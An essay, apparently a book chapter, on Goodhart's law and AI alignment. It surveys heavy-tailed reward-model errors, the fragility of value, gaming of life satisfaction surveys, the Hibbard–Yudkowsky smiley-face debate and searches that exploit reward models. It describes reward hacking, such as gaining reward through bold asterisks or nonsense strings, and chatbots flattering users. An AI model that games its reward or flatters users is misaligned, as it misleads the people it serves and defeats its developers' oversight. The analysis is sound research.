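The model of omitted goods contains no uncertainty. Another approach treats the proxy as the true value plus a random error. The result of selecting for very high scores then depends largely on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution has "light tails" if extreme values become rare very quickly, as with adult height, where nobody is ten times as tall as average. Wealth has "heavy tails", since many people are a thousand times richer than average.

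If a system finds an outcome with an enormous score, either the outcome is enormously good or the score contains an enormous error. When errors have heavy tails and true values don't, the error is by far the likelier explanation, and the score is almost no evidence of how good the outcome is. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a precise version of this, assuming that errors are independent of true values and have sufficiently heavier tails. As the score threshold rises without limit, the expected true value of the outcomes above it approaches the average across all outcomes. If the errors are independent but have light enough tails, and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value also rises without limit.

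Their main concern is the training of language models. Developers know that reward models make mistakes, so they usually penalize a system for straying too far from the model they started with. The usual measure of distance, KL divergence, depends on how often the new system behaves differently and how unlikely the original was to behave that way. Developers hope that a system that stays close to the original can't exploit the reward model's worst errors.

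Heavy-tailed errors undermine this hope. A system can add about 10 to its average score by scoring 1,000 on one answer in a hundred or a million on one answer in 100,000, but the second requires unusual behaviour far less often. If errors have light tails, the original model would almost never have produced such a high-scoring answer, so the penalty is severe. If they have heavy tails, such answers are less rare, and the penalty shrinks towards zero as the scores grow. Kwa and colleagues prove that some systems can therefore earn arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original model and being no more useful than it was. They don't prove that training would find these systems, and they think it often won't.

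El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimization is useless, from a strong one, where it does harm. The strong version can occur when extreme errors in the measure are common enough. They estimate that in such cases, even with a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, selecting anything narrower than the top 49 percent of options can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is about 14 percent, and selecting the top 1 percent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors instead follow a bell curve, their rule of thumb is that a correlation of 0.99 remains useful down to roughly the best option in 50 billion.

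In the cases so far, harder optimization loses the benefits of milder selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a worse case, where the errors are most extreme among the worst outcomes. Harder optimization then selects for terrible outcomes, and the expected true value can fall without limit, even though the errors average zero at every level of true value. The construction is artificial, but it's easy to imagine something similar in a survey. People terrified of their government may give some of the least reliable answers about their satisfaction, including some of the most positive.

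Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors. They examined two open models, both small by current standards, using thousands of random or machine-written texts, and also searched for texts that would get unusually high scores. The results mostly looked light-tailed, but the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

Yet other researchers have found that optimizing hard against reward models makes the results worse. Kwa and colleagues suspect this is because errors and true value are not independent in practice. When they aren't, even light-tailed errors can have this effect. Suppose a measure of wellbeing is exact for very good and very bad lives but noisy for middling ones, with errors that average zero. Nearly all the lives that score above a high enough threshold will then be middling ones whose errors raised their scores.

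Capping the score prevents runaway errors, and a life satisfaction scale that stops at 10 has a cap built in. But a cap can introduce other distortions. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system with capped rewards, which has no incentive to account for huge gains or losses. Similarly, once everyone answers 10, the survey results are the same whether people are happy or have learned to say 10.

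### The fragility of value

Yudkowsky makes the boldest claim in this area, that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless it is controlled by something that has inherited human morals reliably and in detail. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this claim the fragility of value in his essay *An even deeper atheism*.

Yudkowsky's best-known example is boredom. Imagine a system that has learned everything people like about experiences except variety. It finds the best possible experience and never provides another, because any other would score lower. People spend eternity reliving the same moment, and they enjoy it as much the billionth time as the first because they no longer get bored. In a survey, they would report being perfectly satisfied. Yudkowsky thinks that removing consciousness or contact with reality would ruin the future in a similar way, though he doesn't claim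 that every possible omission would.

As an argument about AI, it goes roughly like this:

1. A good future needs several things at once, and losing certain single ones makes it nearly worthless.
2. The people who build a powerful AI system will probably give it values that miss or distort at least one of these.
3. The system will optimize so hard that whatever its values leave out disappears.
4. Nobody will be able to correct it afterwards.
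5. So the future will contain almost nothing of worth.

The first premise treats value as more like a product than a sum. This is very plausible for consciousness but much less so for boredom. A hedonist would see nothing wrong with the endless moment if no other experience is more pleasant. Carlsmith says some of his friends don't object to repeating the best experiences forever, and others would accept experience machines. If Yudkowsky is right, optimizing for these people's values would destroy nearly everything he cares about.

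Katja Grace, an AI researcher, has questioned whether Yudkowsky's examples are typical. Carlsmith reports her point that they are all quite specific ways of being slightly wrong. Removing boredom, for example, is a small change to a list of human values, but it reduces the weight on one of them to zero. Her objection is important because most small errors might instead give a value somewhat too much or too little weight.

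Suppose the robot's proxy includes friendship, one of the four goods, but gives it half the weight it deserves. If utility is a sum, the robot will leave about 7.7 units for friendship, and true utility will fall from 20 to 19.4, a loss of only 3 percent. If utility is a product and the proxy underweights friendship in the corresponding way, the loss is about 15 percent. In both cases, the robot optimizes as hard as it can but keeps some friendship, because even at half their value, the first few units add more to the proxy than extra units of the other goods would.

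Errors in weighting can still be harmful. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can either stay at a stepping stone or go on to the real goal. The goal gives a large reward, but reaching it commits the agent to a long stretch without reward. If the proxy gives even a small reward for being at the stepping stone, the agent may do best by staying there forever. Someone who slightly enjoys having savings for their own sake, and therefore never spends them, makes a similar mistake. The harm depends much less on the size of the error than on whether it removes the system's reason to provide something essential.

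Yudkowsky sometimes makes the more general claim that if you began to alter an exact specification of worthwhile happiness, the value of what an AI system produced would fall rapidly. The closest thing to a formal argument for this that Carlsmith has seen is extremal Goodhart. Two sets of values may agree across the limited range of outcomes that people normally consider, but extreme optimization searches a much larger range, where the correlation breaks down. The best outcome by the slightly wrong values is then no better, by the right ones, than one picked at random.

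Kwa and colleagues prove the same conclusion for heavy-tailed errors, but an average result is much more alarming here than it is for a language model. A language model that falls back to the average of its original answers still works, and its developers have only wasted their effort. If a superintelligent system rearranges the matter in a galaxy and the result is no better than a random arrangement, nobody is left alive. But the theorem depends on assumptions about errors that nobody has shown to hold for human values. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive either, and says that it needs a much better account of when and why the correlation breaks down.

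This effect also depends heavily on the optimization being extreme. Two doctors who disagree slightly about how to weigh a longer life against a more comfortable one would prescribe nearly the same things when treating ordinary patients with ordinary drugs. If each could redesign the human body, one might create people who live for ten thousand years in constant mild pain, and the other would be horrified. When values are very different rather than slightly mistaken, much less optimization is enough to cause harm. A system whose only goal is to make paperclips, the standard example of alien values, will do little for people even if it optimizes only weakly.

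Carlsmith quotes a similar point from the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a track through the city and then split. Utilitarians and religious moralists both approve of giving to charity. Alexander suggests that, taken to extremes, utilitarianism would fill the universe with rats on heroin, while religious morality would have everyone singing songs of praise in giant cubes of semiprecious stones.

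If slight differences in values were enough to make an optimized future nearly worthless, though, the argument would apply to people as well as machines. No two people have exactly the same values, so almost anyone's ideal future would be nearly worthless to almost everyone else. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously but thinks many people, given that much power, would create a future far better than one full of paperclips. If he's right, some differences in values don't ruin the future even under very strong optimization. That is a good reason to doubt that slight differences are always enough, but it doesn't show that a system whose values leave out consciousness would create a good future.

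The third premise could also be false if the system doesn't optimize that hard. Carlsmith asks whether an AI system could have values that "saturate", meaning that limited resources are enough to satisfy them. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several works that propose limiting optimization power for similar reasons. As for the fourth premise, people who noticed the endless moment early enough could add variety to the system's goals and start again. They would have to notice it from outside, because nobody reliving the moment would complain.

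## Reported life satisfaction as a target

The simplest way to find out how someone's life is going is to ask them. Governments and researchers already ask huge numbers of people to rate their lives, and an AI system told to make people better off could use the ratings as its score. That would be more sensible than using GDP or counting smiles, because people usually know their own lives best and can take every part into account.

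### The ladder and the five statements

The best-known question about life satisfaction comes from the psychologist Hadley Cantril, who used it in the 1960s. You imagine a ladder with steps numbered from 0 to 10, where the top is the best possible life for you and the bottom is the worst. Then you say which step you are on now. The World Happiness Report ranks countries by their average answers, and Finland came first in 2023 with 7.8.

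People answering this question decide for themselves what the top and bottom of the ladder are. A farmer whose best possible life is much like her present one, plus a reliable well, may put herself on step 8. A surgeon who hoped to run his hospital may put himself on step 6. Neither is mistaken, but the gap between their answers reflects what each hoped for as well as what each has.

The Satisfaction with Life Scale, which Ed Diener and three colleagues published in 1985, uses five statements instead. One is that your life is close to your ideal in most ways, and another is that you would change almost nothing if you could live it again. You rate your agreement with each from 1 to 7, so totals run from 5 to 35. Using several statements reduces noise because one careless answer matters less. The extra statements don't help much when people want to make a good impression, because they will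 raise all five answers.

Both instruments ask for a judgement about life as a whole, which can differ from how the person feels. An exhausted parent of a newborn might answer 9, but a hedonist would want to know more about the exhaustion. Sumner's theory of authentic happiness comes closest to what these surveys measure, but it requires that people's satisfaction be informed and their own. None of the five theories discussed earlier treats a high answer as good in itself.

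### From a life to a number

People answer a life satisfaction question in two steps. They judge their lives against some standard, and then they turn that judgment into a number. Researchers call the second step the reporting function. Two people with the same view of their lives can have different reporting functions, for example because one of them thinks nobody should ever answer 10.

There are therefore several ways to raise the average:

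- **Better lives.** People's lives improve by their own standards, and they say so.
- **Lower expectations.** People's lives stay the same, but they compare them with something worse or stop hoping for more.
- **A different use of the scale.** People come to use higher numbers for the same view of their lives.
- **Pressure.** People give a higher number than they believe, out of fear or politeness or because they want a reward.
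- **Different respondents.** The survey reaches fewer unhappy people.

Suppose that ten people live in a village. Five answer 8, three answer 5 and two answer 2, which gives an average of 5.9.

| What changes | Answers | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Five 8s, three 5s, two 2s | 5.9 |
| The survey leaves out the two unhappiest people | Five 8s, three 5s | 6.9 |
| Everyone answers one point higher for the same life | Five 9s, three 6s, two 3s | 6.9 |
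| The two unhappiest people answer 7 because an official is watching | Five 8s, three 5s, two 7s | 6.9 |
| The two unhappiest people get lives that they rate at 7 | Five 8s, three 5s, two 7s | 6.9 |

Only the last change makes anyone's life better. It produces exactly the same answers as the official does, so no one could tell the two apart from the answers alone.

Searching for the highest average does not favor improving people's lives over other ways of raising it. Helping the two unhappiest people might mean treating one's depression and finding the other a home, which is slow and expensive and may not work, whereas sending the official is cheap. This is mostly the causal variant of Goodhart's law, and the adversarial variant also applies once village leaders learn that their budget depends on the average.

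Lower expectations are harder to classify because they change what people sincerely think of their lives. Sometimes a good friend would recommend lowering them, as when someone torments himself for not being famous. In other cases, they are adaptive preferences, meaning that people have come to want less because little is available to them. A system that compares only average satisfaction cannot distinguish the two.

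The group of respondents can also change without anyone tampering with the survey. If the two unhappiest villagers move away or die, the average rises to 6.9 in either case. Anyone judging a village or a country by its average should therefore check who has moved away and who has died.

### Adding up the answers

Even if everyone answers honestly, averaging their life satisfaction scores may not be valid. A higher score means more satisfaction, but averaging also requires each step on the scale to represent the same difference in satisfaction. If the steps differ, the group with the higher average score can be the less satisfied one.

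For example, suppose a survey offers three answers, numbered 1 for "not too happy", 2 for "pretty happy" and 3 for "very happy". Everyone in group A answers 2. In group B, 40 percent answer 3 and the rest answer 1. Group A has the higher average, 2.0 to B's 1.8. But the numbers are arbitrary, and someone could equally well number the top answer 5, on the grounds that being very happy is much better than being pretty happy. The same answers would then put B ahead, 2.6 to 2.0. Any number above 3.5 for the top answer has this effect, so B leads whenever the gap between "pretty happy" and "very happy" is more than one and a half times the gap between "not too happy" and "pretty happy".

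*The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) shows how general this problem is. A ranking of two groups survives every possible relabelling of the scale only if one group is at least as happy as the other at every rank, from its happiest members to its least happy. Surveys can hardly ever establish this, partly because two people who both answer "very happy" may differ a lot in how happy they are. Bond and Lang examined nine prominent areas of happiness research, and the data did not meet the conditions for such a ranking.

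Researchers often avoid this problem by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve within each group, but that only works if the spread is exactly the same in both groups. Suppose happiness has a mean of 7 and a variance of 1 in one town, and a mean of 6.5 and a variance of 2 in another. Stretch the scale by replacing each person's happiness *h* with *e*^(*ch*), where *c* is positive. This keeps everyone in the same order. The mean of the stretched values is *e*^(*cμ* + *c*²*σ*²/2), where *μ* is the original mean and *σ*² is the original variance. The exponent is 7*c* + 0.5*c*² for the first town and 6.5*c* + *c*² for the second, so the second town has the higher mean whenever *c* is greater than 1. This happens because the second town has more people at the very top of the scale, and stretching gives them more weight in the mean.

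The reversal is real, but it requires an extreme scale. When *c* is 1, each step is about 2.7 times as large as the one below it, so going from 9 to 10 is worth about 8,000 times as much as going from 0 to 1. I doubt anyone's happiness works like that, and how people use the numbers matters more than what is mathematically possible.

 

In experiments reported in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) found that people's use of survey scales departed only mildly from equal steps. They then rechecked more than 30,000 estimates from over 80 economics papers, allowing for such mild departures. This rarely changed whether something appeared to raise or lower wellbeing, but comparisons of how much different things mattered became unreliable. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) have since extended the check to over 40,000 estimates, and they still describe the departures from equal steps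 as mild.

This is reassuring for a researcher who wants to know whether unemployment makes people less satisfied, but less so for an optimizer, which has to choose between programmes that all help. Suppose a system can afford either to raise ten people from 2 to 4 or to raise 25 people from 7 to 8. If every step on the scale is worth the same, the first programme adds 20 points and the second adds 25, so the system helps the people who are already doing well. If steps near the bottom are worth one and a half times as much as steps near the top, the first programme is better by 30 to 25. Both programmes do good on either scale, but a fairly small error about the scale can lead the system to fund the worse one.

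### What the ratings predict

The best defence of these numbers is that they predict what people do. In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, Kaiser and Oswald (2022) used about 700,000 observations from surveys that followed people in Germany, the UK and Australia for decades. Each year, people rated their satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health. Kaiser and Oswald looked at whether they moved house, separated, changed jobs or went to hospital within the next year.

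The less satisfied people were, the more likely they were to leave, and the relationship was close to a straight line. It also held when the researchers compared each person with themselves in other years, which removes the effect of some people never giving high ratings. In nine of twelve comparisons, the single rating predicted departures better than a set of economic and social facts, such as income, employment and number of children. The margins were mostly narrow, and the researchers acknowledge that nine out of twelve is not decisive, but the result is still impressive given that people seem to make up the rating on the spot.

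These ratings cover particular parts of life, so the results don't directly validate the Cantril ladder. A hospital visit is also an odd example of a departure, since a doctor or relative may make the decision. But the study makes it hard to dismiss satisfaction ratings as meaningless.

The study supports the claim that the number people report reflects how they view their lives. It gives much less support to the claim that their view reflects how their lives are going. The woman whose friends are simulations would rate her friendships highly and would not want to leave them, so her rating would predict her behaviour perfectly. The would-be doctor who has lost her ambition would also give a high rating and stay where she is.

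Departures could still be a useful check on a survey that someone has reason to manipulate. Leaving a home or a job is disruptive, so people are unlikely to leave or stay just to please an interviewer. If reported satisfaction in a town jumps while residents move away as fast as before, something is probably wrong with the survey. But the check fails if residents can't afford to leave, and a system that also optimized for low departures could make leaving harder.

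Nobody was trying to raise the ratings that Kaiser and Oswald studied. The participants had no reason to lie, and their employers and landlords gained nothing from a high score. The results therefore show how informative ratings are before anyone makes them a target.

### Scores that carry stakes

Healthcare offers some evidence about what happens when reported satisfaction becomes a target. American health plans use patient satisfaction to evaluate doctors and set their bonuses. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, also pays hospitals partly according to patient surveys, which made up 30 percent of a hospital's performance score in 2014.

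The most alarming study is *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012), which used a national survey of almost 52,000 American adults, about 36,000 of whom were matched to death records. Patients rated their healthcare from 0 to 10 and said how often their doctors listened, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them. The study compared the most satisfied quarter with the least satisfied quarter, adjusting for factors such as age, income, insurance, chronic disease and previous use of healthcare. The most satisfied patients spent about 9 percent more on prescription drugs and had 12 percent higher odds of a hospital admission. They were also 26 percent more likely to die over an average of nearly four years.

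One possible explanation is that doctors please patients by giving them what they ask for. Patients often request tests and treatments that do them little or no good, and unnecessary treatment carries risks. If this explains the deaths, rewarding doctors for patient satisfaction is dangerous.

Illness may also explain both the satisfaction and the deaths. Very sick people depend on their doctors, see them often and may be grateful to them, and they are more likely to die whatever their doctors do. Against this, Fenton and colleagues point out that the satisfied patients reported better health on average, and that the link became stronger when they excluded people who had three or more chronic diseases and rated their health as poor. But a survey answer and a count of eight diseases are crude measures of illness.

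Critics raised this problem almost immediately. Friedberg, Safran and Schneider (2012), in *Satisfied to Death*, offered several methodological reasons why satisfied patients might have higher costs and death rates. *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient‐Reported Care Experiences and Mortality* reanalysed the same data and found the link between satisfaction and death only for deaths that good medical care usually can't prevent, not for those it often can. This fits well with the idea that dying patients receive kind and attentive care, and is hard to reconcile with satisfied patients dying from bad care. The original team acknowledged in *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (2019) that their first study included few deaths, which made its estimate imprecise. The true increase in mortality could plausibly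 have been anywhere from 5 to 53 percent.

The broader literature mostly conflicts with Fenton and colleagues' result. Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues (2014), in *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality*, found that better patient experiences are associated with better clinical outcomes and safer hospitals. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* cites research showing that Medicare spent about $2,700 less per patient on major surgery at hospitals that patients rated more highly, partly because fewer patients had to be readmitted. Fenton and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence that pleasing patients makes them more likely to die, and it would be a mistake to use it as a standard example of the Goodhart effect.

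Neither side of this dispute directly tests what happens when satisfaction becomes a target, because comparing satisfied with dissatisfied patients doesn't show how doctors respond to a bonus. Fenton and colleagues cite a more relevant finding, that doctors whose pay depended more on patient satisfaction were more likely to provide services of little medical benefit, such as advanced scans for new lower back pain. A doctor can also satisfy such a patient by taking the worry seriously and explaining why a scan wouldn't help, but that takes a longer appointment and earns the same bonus.

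When the government set targets for emergency waiting times in the 2000s, some English hospitals cancelled operations to move staff to the emergency department, according to *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020). Others kept patients waiting in ambulances or put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. Official figures showed that hospitals saw 90 percent of patients within four hours, but only 69 percent of patients surveyed said they had been seen in that time.

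Patients may misremember how long they waited, but a gap of 21 points is too large to dismiss. The survey was useful partly because the hospitals were trying to improve their own records rather than their patients' answers. If the government had rewarded hospitals for the survey results, they would have had a reason to influence the answers too.

A government that made national life satisfaction its official goal would have the same problem on a larger scale. It usually controls, or at least funds, the agency that words the questions and draws the sample, and it could choose to run the survey just after a public holiday. Citizens would also have reasons to adjust their answers. If money goes to unhappy regions, a resident who wants a new hospital has a reason to report low satisfaction. Supporters of a popular government have a reason to report high satisfaction if the average decides whether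 it looks successful. These incentives hardly exist when the survey is used only for research.

### Asking again later

AI companies already face a version of this problem, because they train language models on what people like. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this works badly when people ask for advice about their lives. A person can tell almost immediately whether a piece of code runs, but may need weeks to find out whether confronting their sister was a good idea.

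Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking a chatbot for reassurance about a romantic interest who sends mixed signals. The chatbot replies that the other person is probably just busy. Any one of these answers is fine, and most people would rate it highly. But after weeks of them, the user may still be avoiding an honest look at the situation, and people who rate one reply at a time will never penalize the chatbot for that. They also cite a study in which people readily followed personal advice from AI but were no better off for it, and another in which flattering models made people more dependent on them.

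They want AI companies to offer at least one widely accessible mode that aims at users' long-term wellbeing. Users would opt in, and could pick a "concierge" that carries out requests, a "collaborator" that thinks with them or a "coach" that challenges them. The model would explain its disagreements briefly, and users could always overrule it. Days or weeks later, companies would ask consenting users how things had turned out. At first they would use the answers only to evaluate models, and "where validated" they would also train on them.

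The proposal is more careful than simply telling a model to maximize life satisfaction. Anderson and colleagues suggest the Satisfaction with Life Scale for studies that evaluate models, alongside outcomes specific to each decision. For training, they describe three kinds of signal:

- **Markers within a reply**, such as whether it invites the user to consider someone else's perspective. These are the cheapest, but researchers would have to check that they really lead to better outcomes.
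- **Predictions of how a conversation will turn out**, which a separate model makes from the part that has happened so far.
- **Comparisons of whole conversations**, which favour those that end with less regret or more clarity. These are the most expensive because someone has to collect the outcomes over time.

They would also train for truthfulness and users' agency as separate goals, and put explicit limits on manipulation and unjustified agreement.

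If flattery leads someone into a bad decision, they will often know it a month later, so training a model on their later answer rewards flattery less. Anderson and colleagues concede that follow-up answers may be noisy, biased and few, and that collecting them creates privacy risks. They reply that companies already optimize for engagement and for keeping customers, and nobody checks the long-run effects on people. That is a good argument for trying the proposal, since the alternative is so poor. Google, for instance, once treated hours spent on YouTube as a sign of how happy viewers were with its videos. Thomas and Uminsky report a former engineer's account that this rewarded conspiracy theories, because people who stop trusting other media watch more YouTube.

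A follow-up question might have caught some of that harm, but perhaps less than one would hope. Someone who has come to believe a conspiracy theory may be grateful for the videos that convinced them. A later answer still depends on the person's own view, which the system that gave the advice may have changed.

A woman might ask a chatbot whether to leave a secure office job and train as a nurse. One model encourages her, and six weeks later she is tired, short of money and unsure that she made the right choice. Another model gently talks her out of it and helps her make peace with the job she has, and six weeks later she reports clarity and no regret. Training on her six-week reports favours the second model, even if she would have loved nursing for thirty years. Waiting five years to ask her would give a fairer result if she had become a nurse, but if she had stayed in her job, she might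 never find out what she missed.

The people who answer may also be unrepresentative. Users who had a terrible experience may have deleted the app before the follow-up arrives, which would raise the average just as leaving out the two unhappiest villagers would. And a model that many people consult every day could gradually change what they expect from a job or a marriage, and so how satisfied they say they are, without saying anything false. Limits on manipulation would help only if someone could tell this influence apart from good advice.

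This makes the words "where validated" very important. Researchers could validate a follow-up question by showing that people's answers match other evidence about their lives, much as Kaiser and Oswald compared ratings with later decisions. But they would normally do this before training on the answers, when no model is yet being rewarded for influencing them. A question could pass that test and then become much less informative once training begins. To detect this, researchers would have to keep collecting other evidence during training and watch for answers improving when the other evidence doesn't.

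Waiting also creates a practical problem. *Positive AI* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2024) notes that wellbeing changes slowly, whereas developers optimize AI systems quickly. If a company updates its model every week and asks its question after six weeks, the answers are about a model it has already replaced several times. Training also needs far more feedback than a few willing users can provide. The obvious solution is the second kind of signal on Anderson and colleagues' list, a model that predicts how people will say things turned out. The company can then score every conversation immediately, but it is optimizing the predicted answers instead of people's actual ones.

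## Optimizing against a learned model of wellbeing

Developers train wellbeing models on human judgments to score how well people are doing or how pleasant something is to them. One kind predicts how people will say things turned out. The idea of building a wellbeing model and giving it to a very powerful machine as its goal is at least 25 years old.

### Hibbard's proposal and the tiny smiley faces

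Bill Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, asked how to protect people from machines far more intelligent than they are. He rejected fixed laws like Isaac Asimov's because laws are always ambiguous and a super-intelligent machine could search them for loopholes. He thought the machines should want people to be happy. First, relatively simple machines would learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Developers would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more complex ones, so that people's happiness reinforced the complex machines' behavior and unhappiness discouraged it. The complex machines could also learn to predict future happiness and work towards it.

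Hibbard anticipated one Goodhart effect, warning that a machine told to maximize average happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people. Those deaths would raise the average, as in the village survey. He preferred the model of a mother who values each of her children and focuses on whichever one needs her.

In a draft book chapter circulated in 2006, Yudkowsky quoted the proposal and asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. In *Re: Two draft papers*, an email to several mailing lists, Hibbard (2006) replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer more accurate than any living person, which would "certainly not be fooled" by such pictures. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) also argued that the scenario contradicts itself because it requires an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but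 too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face.

### What they disagree about

The two agree on more than the tone of their emails suggests. Later in the same thread, Yudkowsky (2006) accepts that a superintelligent system could tell a molecular smiley from a smiling person. Even an ordinary neural network could, since the images have different pixels. He worries about whether the system would group the smiley with the good examples of happiness or the bad ones, because nothing in a picture marks which it is.

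In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky imagines training data in which people have labelled three human smiles as positive and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative. Much later, the system encounters its first molecular smiley. The training data fit both a rule that counts it as a smile and a rule that excludes it. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 such images and 2^(2^65,536) possible rules for sorting them into positive and negative. Each label halves the number of rules that still fit, but even a billion labels would leave an enormous number.

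This count doesn't show that learning fails, since it applies equally to tasks that neural networks do well. Any learner favours some rules over others before it gets any data. Yudkowsky argues that the rules it favours may not be the ones we would favour.

Hibbard thinks they would match closely enough. People constantly depend on one another to classify things the same way, and this works well enough for them to understand each other. He expects a sufficiently intelligent machine to classify things as people do if it is rewarded for agreeing with them, at least where people agree among themselves, and nearly everyone agrees that a molecular smiley isn't a human.

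Hibbard and Yudkowsky disagree about whether a capable learner, rewarded for matching human labels, will label new cases as people would. Hibbard thinks it will if it is intelligent enough. Yudkowsky thinks a system can match every label it has been given by following a rule different from the one people use, and that more intelligence would not make it switch.

They also disagree about whether people could step in. Yudkowsky argues that a weak system can't make molecular smileys, so nobody teaches it that they don't count. Once it can make them, a vast number of tiny smiles outweighs people's frowns. Hibbard could answer this example by adding pictures of smileys to the training data, and he says that even simple networks can learn the difference. But somebody has to think of each example in advance, and Yudkowsky already has another, a tiny and very realistic sculpture of a human face.

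The charge of contradiction also fits the 2001 design poorly, because the recognizer in that design comes from "relatively simple machines" and then stays fixed. A much more intelligent planner could know that a smiley isn't a person and still receive its reinforcement from a simpler recognizer that counts the smiley as one. By 2004 Hibbard had replaced the fixed recognizer with one that keeps learning, and he complained that Yudkowsky was attacking the old version.

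*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) retells the email argument between Hibbard and Yudkowsky and cites later critics who, like Hibbard, can't see how a machine that reduces happiness to a number of smileys could count as intelligent. Their objection is about what the machine understands, whereas Yudkowsky's point was about what it is rewarded for.

### How a search finds a model's mistakes

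Nothing about the underlying mechanism requires a superintelligence:

1. People label a sample of scenes, and developers fit a model that reproduces the labels.
2. An optimizer searches for the scenes with the highest scores, including scenes unlike anything in the sample.
3. The model scores some of these unfamiliar scenes too high and others too low. The search throws away the ones with low scores and keeps the ones with high scores.

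Testing the model on fresh examples before using it may not reveal the problem. Yudkowsky tells a story, which he has never managed to trace to a source, about researchers who wanted a network to detect camouflaged tanks for the US Army. They had 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained the network on half of the photographs, and it classified the other half perfectly. But when the Pentagon tried it on different photographs, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather, and their test didn't reveal this because the photographs they held back had the same flaw.

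This flaw causes random mistakes in a tank detector, but searching for the highest-scoring scene makes the mistakes systematic. Suppose a wellbeing model is exactly right about all ordinary scenes, and the best of them is a birthday party that scores 9. Suppose also that strange scenes are all really worth 2, and that the model's errors on them follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 2. A strange scene picked at random will score 2 on average, but the highest score among enough strange scenes will probably exceed the party's 9.

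| Strange scenes searched | Typical highest score among them | What the search chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.0 | The party, worth 9 |
| 1,000 | 8.5 | The party, worth 9 |
| 10,000 | 9.7 | A strange scene, worth 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 11.7 | A strange scene, worth 2 |

Every row uses the same model, and only the thoroughness of the search changes. Making the model more accurate on ordinary scenes would not help, because it already scores them without error. If its errors were heavy-tailed, like those in Kwa and colleagues' theorem, a less thorough search would be enough to select the bad scenes.

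Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, ran a search of this kind on a reward model with two billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The model scored answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The search started from a row of x's and repeatedly replaced one token with another to raise the score. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.

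The word "LOVE" in capitals scored about 4.6 by itself. In the search, adding two asterisks on each side, which is how chatbots mark bold type, raised the score to about 9.0. That gain of about 4.4 points was far larger than the 0.7 points by which "LOVE" beat "miracle".

When the researchers dropped the one-word limit and asked for the best thing ever, one winning answer ended "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" For the worst thing ever, the search produced an answer that named nothing bad. It was supposedly written by someone with a PhD and ended "This famous response WINS!"

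Christian and colleagues compare these strings to the images that researchers create to find what a vision network responds to most strongly. In both cases, the search exaggerates whatever the model has learned to score highly and drops the rest, which for the strings includes grammar. A person would spot the problem immediately. The search for these strings was also unusually free because it could try any token in any position, whereas a chatbot in training starts out writing fluent sentences. The chatbot is therefore less likely to produce nonsense in practice, but it can still learn to sound warm and use a lot of bold type.

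### A wellbeing model trained on short videos

In *How Would The Viewer Feel?*, Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022) built something close to the first stage of Hibbard's plan, though their models predict a viewer's feelings from the video instead of from the viewer's face. They collected silent clips from Reddit and Instagram, averaging about 14 seconds, and paid online workers to label them.

For the first dataset, workers watched 61,046 clips and reported which of 27 emotions, such as awe, disgust and nostalgia, they felt and how strongly. About 13 people labelled each clip. The second dataset contains 26,670 of the same clips, which workers ranked by pleasantness. Nine people compared each pair, and the researchers kept only the pairs on which at least eight agreed.

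A model learns from these comparisons by giving every clip a score. If one clip scores *d* points more than another, the model predicts that people will prefer it with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*d*)). A gap of 0 means a 50 percent chance, and a gap of 2 means about 88 percent. Training adjusts the model until its predictions fit people's choices. This constrains the scores of clips that people compared and of clips that the model has learned to treat as similar, but it doesn't determine what score a scene unlike any of them should get.

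| Task | Best model | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Name one of a clip's three strongest emotions | 68.9% | 11.1% |
| Pick the more pleasant of two clips | 86.7% | 50% |
| Put three or four clips in the right order | 44.6% | 17% |

These results are good for 2022, but less impressive than they look. A model that answered "amusement" every time would score 35.7 percent on the first task. The second task left out every pair that people found hard to agree about. Much of the best model's success also came from earlier training on a large set of videos of human actions. Without that training, it picked the more pleasant clip only 63.4 percent of the time.

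Mazeika and colleagues also tried to predict which clip people would find more pleasant from the emotions that other people had reported. Joy alone was almost useless, at 51 percent accuracy, while all 27 emotions together reached 89.6 percent. Joy may have done so badly partly because they deliberately avoided easy comparisons, such as a joyful clip against a frightening one. Still, the result is evidence against measuring wellbeing with a smile detector, since people also smile out of politeness or nerves, which presumably makes smiles a worse guide to pleasantness than reported joy.

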